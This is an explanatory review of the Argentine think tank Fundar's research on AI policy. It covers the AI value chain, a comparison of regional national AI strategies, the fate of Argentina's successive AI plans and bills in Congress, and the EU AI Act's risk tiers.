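# Fundar's research on AI policy and regulation in Argentina

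## Fundar and the state of AI policy in Argentina

Fundar is a nonprofit think tank in Buenos Aires that researches and designs public policy for Argentina. Since 2021 its staff have written about how the country could build and use more artificial intelligence (AI) and which rules should govern it. Three governments of different parties have promised AI policies since 2018, and members of Congress have filed dozens of AI bills, but Argentina still has no national AI law.

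### The organisation and its work on AI

Sebastián Ceria, an Argentine mathematician who lives in the United States, founded Fundar in 2020. He had earlier started Axioma, a New York firm that analyses financial risk, and, according to Fundar's *Sebastián Ceria*, went on to head Qontigo, which combined Axioma's tools with the STOXX and DAX stock indices. In *Fundar's Mission*, Ceria (2021) wrote that he finances the organisation's operations so that the team does not have to depend on third parties who "limit or condition our agenda", but he did not say how much he gives. He also wrote that independence "by no means makes us neutral", and called for serious investment in science and a government "both big and smart". Fundar's AI research reaches similar conclusions, so it helps to know that its founder held these views at the outset.

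Fundar calls itself an "innovation center for development policy" in *Who We Are* and lists advocacy among its roles, alongside research, policy design and building digital tools. Two of its teams worked together on its fullest study of AI, a 2025 journal article. Four of the five authors belonged to the Data team, which evaluates public policies with quantitative methods. The fifth, Juan O'Farrell, came from Productive Planning, which works on changing what the country produces.

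Fundar now has a separate agenda for AI. *AI for development* promises research, pilot projects and regional networks to spread the use of AI where it could relieve "strategic development bottlenecks". This short statement does not mention regulation. Fundar's *Agendas* also lists AI, alongside energy and biotechnology, as a strategic sector in which the organisation wants Argentine science to yield more products and jobs.

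The publications began with a 2021 report by Feole on how to test AI models before their release. In 2023 López and colleagues examined what AI could do for health care, and Cristallo and colleagues did the same for the justice system. Caldeiro and colleagues studied AI in education in 2024. Luvini, Juara and colleagues examined where Argentina could enter the production of AI, and why the country's plans had stalled, in *Oportunidades para la Argentina en la cadena de valor de la IA* (2025). They drew on published research, official documents and seven interviews, and proposed debating regulation over time but acting at once to spread the use of AI. Guilera, Pomares, Guillén and Luvini studied what the AI bills in Congress would regulate. Their study was published by Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, rather than by Fundar, and Paula Luvini is the only one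 of the four who works at Fundar.

### AI rules in December 2026

Governments can steer AI with texts such as laws, national strategies and non-binding guidelines, which are often conflated in Argentine debate. Congress passes laws, which courts and agencies can enforce against companies and citizens. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, measures and responsibilities for developing and using AI. A ministry can publish one without a vote in Congress, and the next government can drop it as easily. A non-binding guideline recommends conduct, and no one can fine a company merely for ignoring it. It may still influence officials, because auditors can ask them whether they followed it.

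Luvini and colleagues found no AI regulation in force in January 2025. Legislators had filed more than 25 AI bills in 2024 but passed none. There was still no regulation in force in late November 2026. Morrison Foerster, a US law firm that tracks AI rules by country, lists only recommendations and pending bills for Argentina. Congress was due to end its ordinary session on 30 November, and Brovelli, in *Cuenta regresiva para el fin de las sesiones ordinarias*, reported that the opposition had passed no initiatives all year. Sullivan, in *Enojo con LLA*, reported that senators of La Libertad Avanza, President Javier Milei's party, refused to take up a bill against AI-generated nude images of women and girls.

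Legislators are still proposing AI bills. *Diputados impulsan proyecto de "protección laboral" frente a la inteligencia artificial* (Sieira, 2026), published on 25 November, describes one from the opposition deputy Santiago Cafiero on jobs lost to AI and automation. The bill would provide for retraining, give affected workers priority for redeployment and penalise companies that did not comply.

Milei's government prefers not to regulate AI. In an essay that Futurism quoted in June 2026, the president argued that Argentina should "keep AI unregulated", the first of three pillars of his AI plan. Another pillar is a new type of company, the non-human corporation. The government included it in a bill to reform the Companies Law, number 19,550, which it sent to Congress on 29 May, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. AI agents or robots could run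 such a corporation, sign contracts and hold assets with no human shareholder, but a human would still have to answer for its debts, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) pointed out.

Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reported on the minister Federico Sturzenegger's defence of the proposal before Senate committees in June. It was still a bill on 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts considered it a leap into the void. The proposal falls under company law and would determine who can own and run a firm, not how developers must build or test an AI system.

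Older, general laws cover some uses of AI. The most important is the Personal Data Protection Law (No. 25,326) of 2000, which applies to AI systems that process information about identifiable people. The Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP) enforces it. JURIST's *Why Argentina’s Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI* (2025) says the law was very progressive for its time but predates the European Union's general data protection rules and much of the technology it now has to cover. The AAIP drafted a replacement that reached Congress in 2022–2023. The Chamber of Deputies received another replacement bill on 16 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Law (Bill No. 3397-D-2026) including data protection regulation* lists it as under deliberation. Consumer protection, intellectual property and criminal law also apply to some uses of AI, and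 several of the 2024 bills would have amended them.

Non-binding texts are more common. On 2 June 2023, the national government adopted its Recommendations for Reliable Artificial Intelligence (Provision 2/2023), which set out principles for developers and describe their responsibilities. A September 2024 guide for public and private bodies explains how to respect lawfulness, consent and transparency at each stage of a system's life, from design to maintenance. For 2026, the OECD's list *AI initiatives from Argentina* includes a prompting guide for civil servants and a guide to AI agents.

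The most detailed of these documents is a guide from SIGEN, the internal audit office of the national executive. Bertolotti's *Nación aprobó una guía de control para regular la Inteligencia Artificial* reported its approval on 22 June 2026. The guide covers only the federal public sector and, according to Marval's *SIGEN Sets Controls for the Use of AI in the Public Sector*, separates two situations.

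SIGEN's guide covers two situations. In the first, an employee uses ChatGPT or Copilot on their own initiative. The agency should have a usage policy, train its staff and keep confidential or personal information out of the tool, in line with Law 25,326. A person must review the output before it supports a significant decision. In the second, an agency builds AI into its own processes. It must justify the choice of AI beforehand, name the people in charge, check the data and test the system in a secure environment. It must also keep records that would let someone reconstruct what the system did. In both cases, public officials remain responsible for the decision. Agencies' contracts with suppliers must include the same security and audit requirements. The guide will serve as a reference in future audits, which gives agencies a practical reason to follow it. It does not apply to a private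 hospital or bank that uses AI for its own purposes.

Binding AI rules do exist at the provincial level. El Cronista reported that the Province of Buenos Aires has issued a resolution requiring all provincial bodies to meet set standards whenever they design, buy or deploy AI. This resolution, too, governs the state's own conduct.

Regulatory sandboxes also recur in Fundar's work and in the strategies of neighbouring countries. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which developers test a system under adapted rules before general release. Luvini and colleagues take their definition from Feole's 2021 report, which describes sandboxes as monitored spaces for experimenting with a model before it reaches the market or the public. For example, a data protection agency might let two hospitals try a diagnostic tool for six months and review error reports during the trial before deciding what to require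 of every hospital. A sandbox needs an authority to run it and existing rules to adapt, which in Argentina today would be general laws such as Law 25,326.

### The AI value chain

Fundar's case for an active AI policy starts from an account of how AI is made. Economists use the term "value chain" for the activities that take a product from conception through production to the final consumer. Luvini and colleagues reviewed several value chains for AI, including one by Härlin and colleagues with six links, from computing hardware to specialised services, and settled on a simpler version with three. They acknowledge that the borders between links are less clear in practice and that their version leaves out the feedback between them.

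| Link | What it produces | Data | Computing power | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base technologies and models | Foundation models, new neural network designs, new learning techniques | Very large volumes | Very high | Highly qualified AI specialists with close ties to scientific research |
| 2. Adaptation of models | Models adjusted to one field or task | Smaller sets, but still substantial, above all from the field itself | Much lower, though still specific to AI | AI specialists who also know the field, again with close research ties |
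| 3. Integration into software | Applications that use a model without changing it | No large volumes | No advanced capacity | Technical training, but not necessarily expertise in AI or the field |

Luvini and colleagues mention models that process clinical data and classify diagnoses, and such a product can illustrate the whole chain. It begins with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many purposes. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a competitive one. An Argentine team could then fine-tune the model (adjust its internal parameters for a specific task) on notes from local hospitals that doctors have already labelled with diagnoses. The team would need machine learning specialists, clinicians, specialised processors and lawful access to patients' records, so the data protection law directly affects this step. Finally, a software company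 could build the adapted model into the program where doctors write their notes, so that a suggested diagnosis appears beside the text. Its programmers could design the screen and connect the systems without knowing how to train a model.

The Argentine state has its own product near the end of this chain, an assistant called MIA that appears in the OECD's list. MIA works inside the national government's chatbot and runs on Llama 4, an open model from the US company Meta. Meta did the costly work of the first link. If the government's developers connected the model without modifying it, their work belongs to the third link.

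The line between adapting a model and training a new base model is harder to draw, since some useful local models are small and are trained on data that are "large but not enormous". Luvini and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by the number of calculations used in training, and they cite a European threshold of 10²⁴. The correct figure is 10²⁵. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, regulators presume that general-purpose models above this threshold pose systemic risk.

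All three links draw on what the article calls necessary conditions, though the demand falls steeply from the first link to the third. There are four:

- **Infrastructure** means computing power, fast and reliable connections, and secure storage. A firm or laboratory can rent computing power remotely, so the machines need not stand in Argentina.
- **Good data** means large, diverse and representative sets. Someone has to collect them, store them, check and clean them, and process them before a model can learn anything, and a failure at any of these steps carries through to the model.
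- **Trained people** include specialists, but also citizens who understand what AI can and cannot do. A tool that predicts who will be in trouble in a snowstorm, trained on another country's data, will not serve in Patagonia without local data and adjustments, and someone has to know that before buying it.
- **Research and development** covers specialised centres, universities with links to business, and companies that develop new models.

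The list draws on earlier work on value chains and on the Latin American AI index published by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. It is a framework for sorting policies. It does not measure how much of each condition a country needs before firms can move up a link in the value chain, so a finance minister could not use it to decide whether to spend additional money on scholarships or processors.

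Luvini and colleagues place Argentine firms in the second and third links on this map. Some fine-tune models or build solutions with known algorithms, and others put models into software for end users. No Argentine company develops large foundation models, although the country's scientific institutions can contribute to base technologies on an experimental scale. Luvini and colleagues finished writing just after the release of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost far less to develop than its rivals. They thought it was too early to conclude that the barrier to the first link had fallen.

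The placement is plausible, but it rests on examples, and the article gives no count of firms in each link. The closest figure it gives is for public funding from the national agency for research and innovation, which supported 82 companies and individual developers working on AI solutions, along with 17 academic centres, between 2016 and 2022. This confirms that there is a small community of developers, but not how many adapt models and how many only build applications around them.

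The distinction matters for wages as well as exports. Luvini and colleagues cite research by Berg and colleagues, which found that some stages of AI work paid very little even by the standards of developing countries, while others paid very well even by those of rich countries. Luvini's team argues that moving into the more complex stages will take more specialists, research funding and equipment. In early 2025 they judged Argentina's capacity insufficient in all three.

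## National AI strategies compared, abroad and in Argentina

Luvini and colleagues read the official AI strategies of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. They sorted the measures under the four necessary conditions (infrastructure, data, trained people, and research and development), then looked at regulation and at governance, meaning who has to carry out each measure and who checks that they did. To find out why Argentina had never carried out a plan of its own, they used documents and their seven interviews with people in business, science and the state to build a chronology covering three governments.

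### Four strategies in the region

National AI strategies spread quickly. By May 2020, the Canadian research institute CIFAR had counted 28 national and regional strategies, heavily concentrated in Western Europe, North America and East Asia. Some focused on research and others covered many areas without saying what the government would do, but the largest group covered many areas and set out specific measures. Specific targets usually come with a budget, which makes it easier to check whether a government has done what it promised.

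Brazil's strategy dates from 2021. The other three are from 2024, and those of Chile and Uruguay update earlier versions.

| | Brazil | Chile | Colombia | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Three bodies share responsibility, without specific roles | Named bodies and end dates for every action | Specific mechanisms for follow-up and evaluation | Still to be defined |
| Research measures | General | Specific | Specific | General |
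| Infrastructure | Left to a separate digital government strategy | Supercomputing study and data centre plan | No concrete measures | A promise to design a plan |
| Access to data for training models | Yes | Yes | None noted | Yes |
| Ethics measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Proposed in general terms | In chosen areas, by December 2025 | Proposed in general terms | No |
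| Data governance | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The four governments agree most on research and education. All four plan closer links between AI researchers and industry, and Chile's strategy includes a fund for joint projects between universities and companies. All four would also teach the public about AI, starting in basic education, and expand university courses. Chile, Colombia and Uruguay add scholarships for master's degrees and doctorates.

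Every strategy also addresses ethics, but some measures are much stronger than others. Brazil's requires fairness, accountability and transparency when the state buys algorithms, and Colombia's provides for ethical audits of algorithms and publication of the results. Uruguay's only encourages private companies to adopt ethical principles.

Chile has the clearest governance. Its science ministry coordinates the strategy with 14 other ministries and agencies, each action has at least one body responsible for it, and officials review progress every six months. The finance ministry, for instance, was to publish a data management strategy for the public sector by June 2025. In Uruguay, the digital government agency, Agesic, led the drafting, but nobody had yet settled who would run the strategy afterwards.

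Some of the table's entries depend on judgement. Luvini and colleagues credit only Chile and Colombia with data governance policies, but they also report that Brazil's strategy includes a policy for controlling data quality, which another reader could reasonably have counted. The article gives no rules for deciding such cases, so the counts are best read as a guide to what the documents emphasise.

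Luvini and colleagues found no budget for any of the four strategies in official sources. They note that CENIA had credited Colombia with one, but based on an earlier version. Their comparison doesn't use Brazil's newer plan, the *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* for 2024–2028, which the government presented in July 2024, six months before they finished writing, and which it said would cost about 23 billion reais. The comparison therefore makes Brazil look vaguer than it was by then, and it leaves out the regional example that would best have supported Fundar's argument for attaching money to goals.

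They also describe these as the four countries in the region with an official strategy. That was no longer true of Latin America as a whole, because Costa Rica's science ministry had published one for 2024–2027 in October 2024. Peru's case is less clear. Its government had passed a law to promote AI in 2023, but its strategy for 2021–2026 had circulated only as a draft. Costa Rica would have been a useful addition because it is much smaller than Argentina and has far less money for research.

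A larger difficulty is that these are plans, and Luvini and colleagues acknowledge that governments had not yet begun many of the actions. They argue that a measure's inclusion in all four strategies is a sign of its importance for developing AI, but it may also be a sign that governments copy one another. Uruguay drew up its strategy with technical help from UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF, which also worked on Chile's supercomputing study. The officials who wrote Argentina's 2019 plan used Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, China and Finland as references. The comparison shows what a conventional AI strategy in the region looks like, but it can't show whether scholarships or university–industry funds produced more AI companies in Chile than the country would otherwise have had.

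### Macri's plan of 2019

Argentina's only finished plan was respectable by those conventions. Mauricio Macri's government wrote it in 2018 and 2019, partly because it wanted to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The decree that approved Argentina's digital agenda in November 2018 referred explicitly to reaching OECD standards. Argentina also chaired the G20 that year, and the G20 countries adopted the OECD's AI principles the year after.

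The Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* set the goal of making Argentina a regional leader by 2030. It has chapters on all four necessary conditions, and others on AI in the state and in companies, the effects on work, ethics and regulation, international links, an innovation laboratory and public awareness. Each area has a vision, objectives, targets and indicators. The economic case came from CIPPEC, another Argentine think tank, which had modelled fast, neutral and slow adoption of AI and found that growth could be 1.4% above its historical trend in the most favourable scenario.

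The government did much less to ensure that anyone would carry out the plan. The ministry wrote that it had requested a specific line in the national budget, but it never received one. Macri's officials presented the plan on 6 December 2019, four days before he left office. Luvini and colleagues write that no administrative resolution backed it, although elsewhere in the same article they say the government approved it on its last day. Either way, the next administration inherited a plan with no funding and little or no legal standing.

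Officials consulted widely on the plan with universities, companies, public bodies and civil society, but participants told Luvini and colleagues that the choice of what went into the final text seemed random. Aguerre and Levy, who evaluated the plan in 2022, heard similar complaints from their interviewees, some of whom also said that practically one person had written and coordinated it. The plan's opening page lists a single coordinator. Critics in civil society and science objected that nobody had first asked what Argentina needed the technology for and who would benefit.

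Luvini and colleagues conducted seven interviews, which is few for three sectors. They do not name the people they spoke to, explain how they chose them or publish their questions. This barely weakens their account of the 2019 plan, because the most important facts (the date, the missing budget) don't depend on anyone's memory and Aguerre and Levy support the rest. However, the two studies' interviews may include some of the same people, since not many took part in the process.

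### Does Argentina have a national strategy?

The OECD described Argentina's AI strategy as complete in 2022, and other publications have repeated this. Luvini and colleagues disagree. They point out that the plan had no budget or resolution, that no official Argentine website carries it, and that no later government published an update or reported on its targets. Readers have to get the text from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation.

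The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a strategy. If a published document is enough, the 2019 plan qualifies, at least for the few days before Macri left office. Luvini and colleagues ask whether a government supports the plan, and none has since December 2019. Their question is more useful to a company deciding whether to invest or a student choosing a degree.

But some of their reasons are weaker than others. They also found no budget in the Brazilian, Chilean, Colombian or Uruguayan strategies, and Uruguay had not decided who would be in charge, yet they count all four as official. Argentina's case differs because its government never put the plan on an official website and its successors dropped it.

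The OECD's catalogue contradicts this less than it might seem to, because a listing there shows that a document exists but is not evidence that officials are following it. The ministry had promised permanent monitoring and evaluation, but the OECD's entry for the plan, *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, records no evaluation.

### Fernández's centre and the loan

Alberto Fernández's government, which took office in December 2019, kept the plan as a "reference document" and wrote no replacement. Santiago Cafiero, then chief of cabinet and now the deputy behind the bill on jobs lost to AI, told the Senate in 2020 that the plan had neither an administrative structure nor an approved budget. The pandemic had also taken over the government's technology agenda. Former officials gave Luvini and colleagues another explanation, that the government had chosen to include AI in every policy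 area without a plan to connect them. The small sample matters more for this claim, because officials explaining afterward why something wasn't done have reason to describe it as a choice.

The government became more active halfway through its term. In November 2021 the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs created an AI programme to coordinate ministries, universities and unions. The programme's most important proposal was CAMIA, the Argentine Multidisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Consultants who prepared the project said that the AI sector had no recognised body to coordinate it or speak for it, and that little of what researchers produced reached companies.

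CAMIA was meant to address both problems. For example, a mining company that wanted to predict equipment failures could have gone to the centre, which would have brought mining experts and AI specialists together to produce something the company could use. The centre would also have coordinated discussion of regulation. The consultants studied centres in Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile, and recommended starting CAMIA inside an existing autonomous institution with board seats for private companies.

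The money was to come from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. It approved US$35 million on 9 June 2023, only part of which was meant for AI. According to the IDB's *Support Program for Knowledge Economy Exports*, the loan is for training people for knowledge-based industries, bringing researchers and companies together on AI technologies, and helping companies sell abroad. Fernando Peirano, who ran the national agency for research and innovation, told El Cronista before the approval that he wanted better-funded university teaching in computing, as well as AI tools that non-specialists in exporting companies could use. The newspaper added that there were no plans to build an Argentine version of ChatGPT.

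In October 2023 the agency invited consortia of companies and research institutions to propose AI projects in logistics, mining, bioinformatics and agroindustry, with grants of up to 320 million pesos each. It extended the deadline to 20 December, ten days after a new president took office, and never awarded the grants.

Other parts of the same government worked on AI separately. They published a roadmap for using AI in the national administration, started a programme on AI in Spanish and another on transparency and personal data, and joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. The programme on personal data could observe and diagnose but had no means of stopping illegal use. In September 2023 the chief of cabinet's office set up a group of ministries to design a comprehensive strategy. The group first met on 9 November, a month before the government left office.

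### Milei's first year

Javier Milei's government did not take up the 2019 plan, CAMIA or the unfinished call for projects. It talked about AI far more than its predecessors, and Milei and his advisers said that Argentina could become a global hub by attracting data centres and keeping AI free of regulation. Since no AI rules were in force, Luvini and colleagues took the promised deregulation to mean that the government would not propose any.

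Few concrete measures followed in 2024. In December, Milei opened an AI Week that many multinationals attended, but public research institutions were conspicuously absent. The most tangible outcome Luvini and colleagues could find was a prize of US$5,000 plus computing time on Clementina, a state supercomputer. The government also announced a nuclear plan to supply electricity for AI but published no document or details, and by January 2025 it had presented no data centre investments.

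Meanwhile it cut funding for public universities and scientific institutions and halted the work of the research and innovation agency. Luvini and colleagues regard this as worse than inaction, because the cuts weakened training, research and links with industry, which all four neighbouring strategies aim to strengthen. Their sympathies are clear here, and they acknowledge only briefly that the old subsidies may have been inefficient. Even if the subsidies were inefficient, the cuts still contrast with the neighbours' written plans.

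Fundar names the lack of continuity between governments as one of the main barriers to an Argentine AI policy. Argentina's recent history partly supports this, since Fernández ignored Macri's plan and Milei abandoned Fernández's centre. But governments change in other countries too. Sebastián Piñera's centre-right government published Chile's first AI policy in 2021, and Gabriel Boric's left-wing government updated it in 2024 instead of starting again.

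Argentina's governments also ran out of time because of their own delays, as Luvini and colleagues recognise. Macri's officials finished their plan in his last week in office. Fernández's officials took almost two years to create a programme and three and a half to secure a loan. Neither government left behind a plan with a budget, a legal basis and a working institution, which the next president would have found harder to drop. Even such a plan might not have survived under Milei, who cut the budgets of institutions much older than CAMIA.

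### The loan and the national plan since January 2025

When Luvini and colleagues finished their article in January 2025, the government had spent nothing from the IDB loan and announced nothing about it. The loan runs for five years, according to El Cronista's *Al Gobierno le llegaron u$s 35 millones y los va a invertir*, so it was still available to Milei, although it had come too late for Fernández to use. The IDB lists a general procurement notice dated 22 January 2025, which suggests that officials were preparing to use the money around that time.

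On 23 July 2025 the bank approved US$400,000 in technical assistance, partly to help Milei's innovation secretariat carry out the loan programme, according to IDB's *Support in the implementation and evaluation of reforms to facilitate foreign trade*. An amended loan contract appeared in November. In 2026 the agency that Luvini and colleagues had described as paralysed opened a new call for AI projects, with up to US$10 million from the loan.

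The rules in FONARSEC's *Bases y Condiciones Convocatoria de Economía del Conocimiento con aplicación de I.A* (2026) resemble those of the call that failed in 2023. FONARSEC is the agency's fund for projects in particular sectors. Consortia can apply for grants for AI projects in agroindustry, energy and mining, or health. As in 2023, they must pay 20% of the cost themselves. The aim is still to meet the needs of Argentine industry and increase exports.

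The 2023 call listed public and nonprofit research institutions among the members of a consortium. The 2026 rules require a private consortium to include a company active in the knowledge economy, and a public–private one to include a national public sector body as well. A group of companies can therefore apply without a university, so the 2026 call does less to strengthen the weak link between researchers and industry that CAMIA was supposed to repair. The provisions on the call's aims, institutions and funding do not mention CAMIA.

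The first stage has a modest US$3 million, two thirds of it for public–private consortia, and each project can receive up to US$500,000. At that maximum, the money would cover six projects, far fewer than the agency supported between 2016 and 2022. The awards also depend on the agency having budget available when it signs the agreements, and recent Argentine AI policy gives applicants reason to be cautious. Still, Milei's government has kept the loan, although it dropped CAMIA.

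The government has also taken a step towards a national strategy. On 11 September 2025 it published the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Invitación a Presentar Expresiones de Interés*, which asked consulting firms to help draft strategic guidelines and an institutional and regulatory framework to promote AI. Another IDB loan, for innovation across the provinces, would pay for the work. Firms had until 26 September to respond and needed at least three earlier projects on AI, public policy and innovation. Experience in Europe counted in their favour, even though the government presents itself as an alternative to European regulation. The notice's phrase "responsible, equitable, and strategic" use of AI is closer to the language of the 2019 plan than to Milei's speeches.

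That work does not appear to have produced a successor to the 2019 plan. Alongside the plan, the OECD lists more recent Argentine initiatives, including a training programme that has reached more than 600 public employees, a justice ministry programme and several provincial and municipal projects, but no new national strategy. In his June 2026 essay, Milei sets out what he wants under three pillars but does not assign tasks to agencies or set dates, so the essay would not pass the test that Luvini and colleagues applied to Macri's plan.

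Universidad Austral's *Argentina and artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in January that Argentina ranked sixth in the Latin American AI Index, with strong innovation and talent but weaker adoption, governance and active policies. Fundar drew on this index for its necessary conditions, so the ranking is not a fully independent check on Fundar's diagnosis.

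## What the AI bills in Congress propose, and how the EU AI Act compares

Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025), in *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*, analysed 43 AI bills that were before Argentina's Congress to identify legislators' priorities, the most common approaches to regulation and the topics that were missing. They compared the bills on three dimensions: their regulatory features, the factors that enable AI, and AI's possible effects. The abstract does not give the results for each dimension.

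### Two bills on the three dimensions

Bill 2505-D-2023 can illustrate the framework, although Guilera and colleagues might classify it differently. Victoria Morales Gorleri, a deputy from Macri's party, PRO, filed it in June 2023. It would be a new, general law binding anyone who develops, researches or uses AI. *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?* (Glasserman Apicella, 2024) lists its main provisions. The bill would create a supervisory authority called ASIA, set up procedures for certifying AI systems and require risk assessments with plans to reduce the risks. It would also ban the use of AI to discriminate and let people ask how an algorithm works.

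The bill, *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), does much less about enabling factors. Its first article includes innovation among the bill's aims, but none of the ten provisions on Glasserman Apicella's list would fund processors, data or research. The effects the bill addresses are mostly harms to people's rights, privacy and safety.

*Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*, a bill in the Chamber of Deputies, is nearly the opposite of the previous proposal, though a simple count of "AI regulation bills" would include both. It would promote AI in strategic industries, create national centres for applied AI, open up data for training models and encourage the state to buy AI products. Its main enabling factors are research centres and data, and its intended effect is higher productivity. The centres resemble CAMIA, which Fernández's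 government planned but never opened.

Glasserman Apicella works for DataGénero, an Argentine observatory that studies data from a gender perspective and favours regulation. She called Morales Gorleri's bill a good start but too vague. For example, it would "encourage" monitoring committees, while she wanted enforceable duties. She also thought civil society should have seats on ASIA. She faulted another bill, 1472-D-2023 by Jimena Latorre and Facundo Manes, for leaving most of the rules to the agency that would apply them. That bill would require developers to register AI systems at any stage of their life. The agency could also stop research that violated principles such as "peace and justice", which would leave a university laboratory with little idea in advance of what might get its project halted.

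### What the bills are about

In July 2025, the library of Argentina's Congress compiled its own list of AI bills in *Inteligencia artificial* (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025). The list has 47 bills, 13 from the Senate and 34 from the Chamber of Deputies. They can be roughly sorted by title.

| Subject, judging by the title | Bills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General rules for AI, or changes to several laws at once | 13 | A legal framework with a national register of AI systems |
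| Sexual or degrading images made with AI | 9 | Criminal penalties for AI-generated images of child abuse |
| New public bodies or congressional commissions | 8 | A federal AI observatory |
| Education and training | 6 | A national AI literacy plan |
| Elections | 3 | Disqualifying candidates who manipulate voters with AI |
| Consumer protection | 2 | Suppliers' duties to inform customers when they use AI |
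| Other | 6 | Rules for AI in voice-over work |

General laws are the largest group but still a minority. Luvini and colleagues found a similar mixture in the bills of 2024, with no clear trend. Many bills would regulate AI in general and others a single use, and some would amend existing laws while others would create new ones. The researchers took this variety, and the fact that none of the bills had passed, as a sign that Argentina lacked consensus on AI.

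That explanation is only partly convincing. Most bills fail in any legislature, and different bills don't necessarily compete. A ban on AI-generated child abuse images, for example, doesn't conflict with a literacy plan. On some subjects legislators seem to agree more than the number of bills suggests. Fifteen deputies, including several from President Milei's party, signed the 2024 bill on child abuse images, although he wants to keep AI unregulated. Deputies from other parties proposed similar changes to the same part of the Criminal Code. These bills may have stalled because the government controls the agenda or because Congress lacked time, and classifying bills by content doesn't show which explanation is right.

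We also can't learn much about a bill's chances of passing by classifying it. We would need to know who sponsored it, which committees had to approve it and whether the government would give it time. Classification doesn't measure quality either. A bill with a supervisory authority, a register and a certification scheme will score well on a checklist of regulatory tools even if nobody could staff the authority. And since the bills haven't become law, we can't observe their effects. Guilera and colleagues' third dimension covers the effects AI might have, not what a law would change.

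### Why the counts differ

DataGénero commented on nine bills, Guilera and colleagues on 43, and the library listed 47. The counts differ mostly because each included different kinds of bills. DataGénero chose bills to regulate or promote AI, mostly general ones, and left out the many bills to change criminal, electoral and consumer law. The library's broader list includes a bill on people who work through digital platforms, another on compulsory robotics lessons, and a third on a commission for "neurorights", or legal protection for the brain and mental privacy. Another entry only asks the government to sign a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

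The counts also cover different periods. Luvini and colleagues counted more than 25 bills from 2024 alone, while DataGénero covered 2023 and 2024. The library's list runs from August 2023 to July 2025, and 22 of its bills have 2024 file numbers. Luvini and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the bills study, but the university's series lists it under 2025. *Regulaciones e inteligencias artificiales en Argentina*, a 2024 article by Vercelli, covers policies and bills from 2018 to 2023, so it misses most of the recent growth.

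El Cronista has published other figures. *El uso de la IA en el Estado* counted 19 AI bills in the lower house alone. *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso* reported on a hearing about 18 proposals, where the experts agreed that legislators should combine them and work on them together. Daniel Gollan, the deputy who chaired the hearing, later filed his own general bill.

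Some proposals also appear twice, so the number of bills can rise without any new proposals. Argentine bills lapse if neither house passes them within about two years, so their sponsors file them again. In March 2025, Senator Romero asked the Senate to reinstate his 2023 bill on controlling AI (Romero, 2025). The library's list includes three pairs of bills from the same deputies with nearly identical titles, so its 47 entries contain at most 44 separate proposals.

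### Bills filed in 2026

Most of the 2024 bills will have lapsed by now unless one house approved them or somebody refiled them. One bill that returned, *Presupuestos Mínimos para la Promoción del desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2026), would promote AI and declare its development a matter of national and strategic interest. It has the same title and opening article as the 2024 bill that Silvana Giudici and eight other deputies signed.

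Other bills from 2026 are narrower. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) covers only the national state. It would set rules for how agencies design, buy and use AI, including rules on human supervision and transparency about automated decisions. SIGEN's guide already recommends some of these practices, but a law would stay in force after the officials who approved the guide leave. *Regulación del uso de sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial aplicados a la protección* (2026) would instead amend the Personal Data Protection Law. An advantage of this approach is that an agency already exists to enforce that law.

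A broader bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house, would regulate AI and also build up national data, computing power and expertise. It would apply to public bodies, companies, individuals and research institutions, and to foreign firms that offer AI services to users in Argentina. Read literally, its article on scope would cover a student using a chatbot. The bill combines regulation and enabling factors, two of the dimensions in the study of the bills, more fully than the 2023 bill did.

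None of these bills had become law by late November 2026, but they give a future majority more texts to choose from.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has already put much of this into a single law, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which came into force in August 2024. *Gobernanza y Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial desde la primera óptica de OpenAI* (Fierro Rodríguez) explains that the Act ties its requirements to a system's level of risk. That risk depends mainly on how the system is used. The Act places many obligations on a company that uses AI to screen job applicants and almost none on one that uses similar technology to sort holiday photographs.

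| Level | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, mass collection of face images from the internet | Nobody may sell or use these systems | February 2025 |
| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, some medical devices | Risk management, checks on data, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale | August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, as first adopted |
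| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties for the system | None |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The boundaries between risk levels also need explaining. According to Economist & Jurist's *Gobernanza de IA*, the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. A country that copied the Act would have to write its own guidance or follow Europe's.

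The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they built the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the largest models have further duties.

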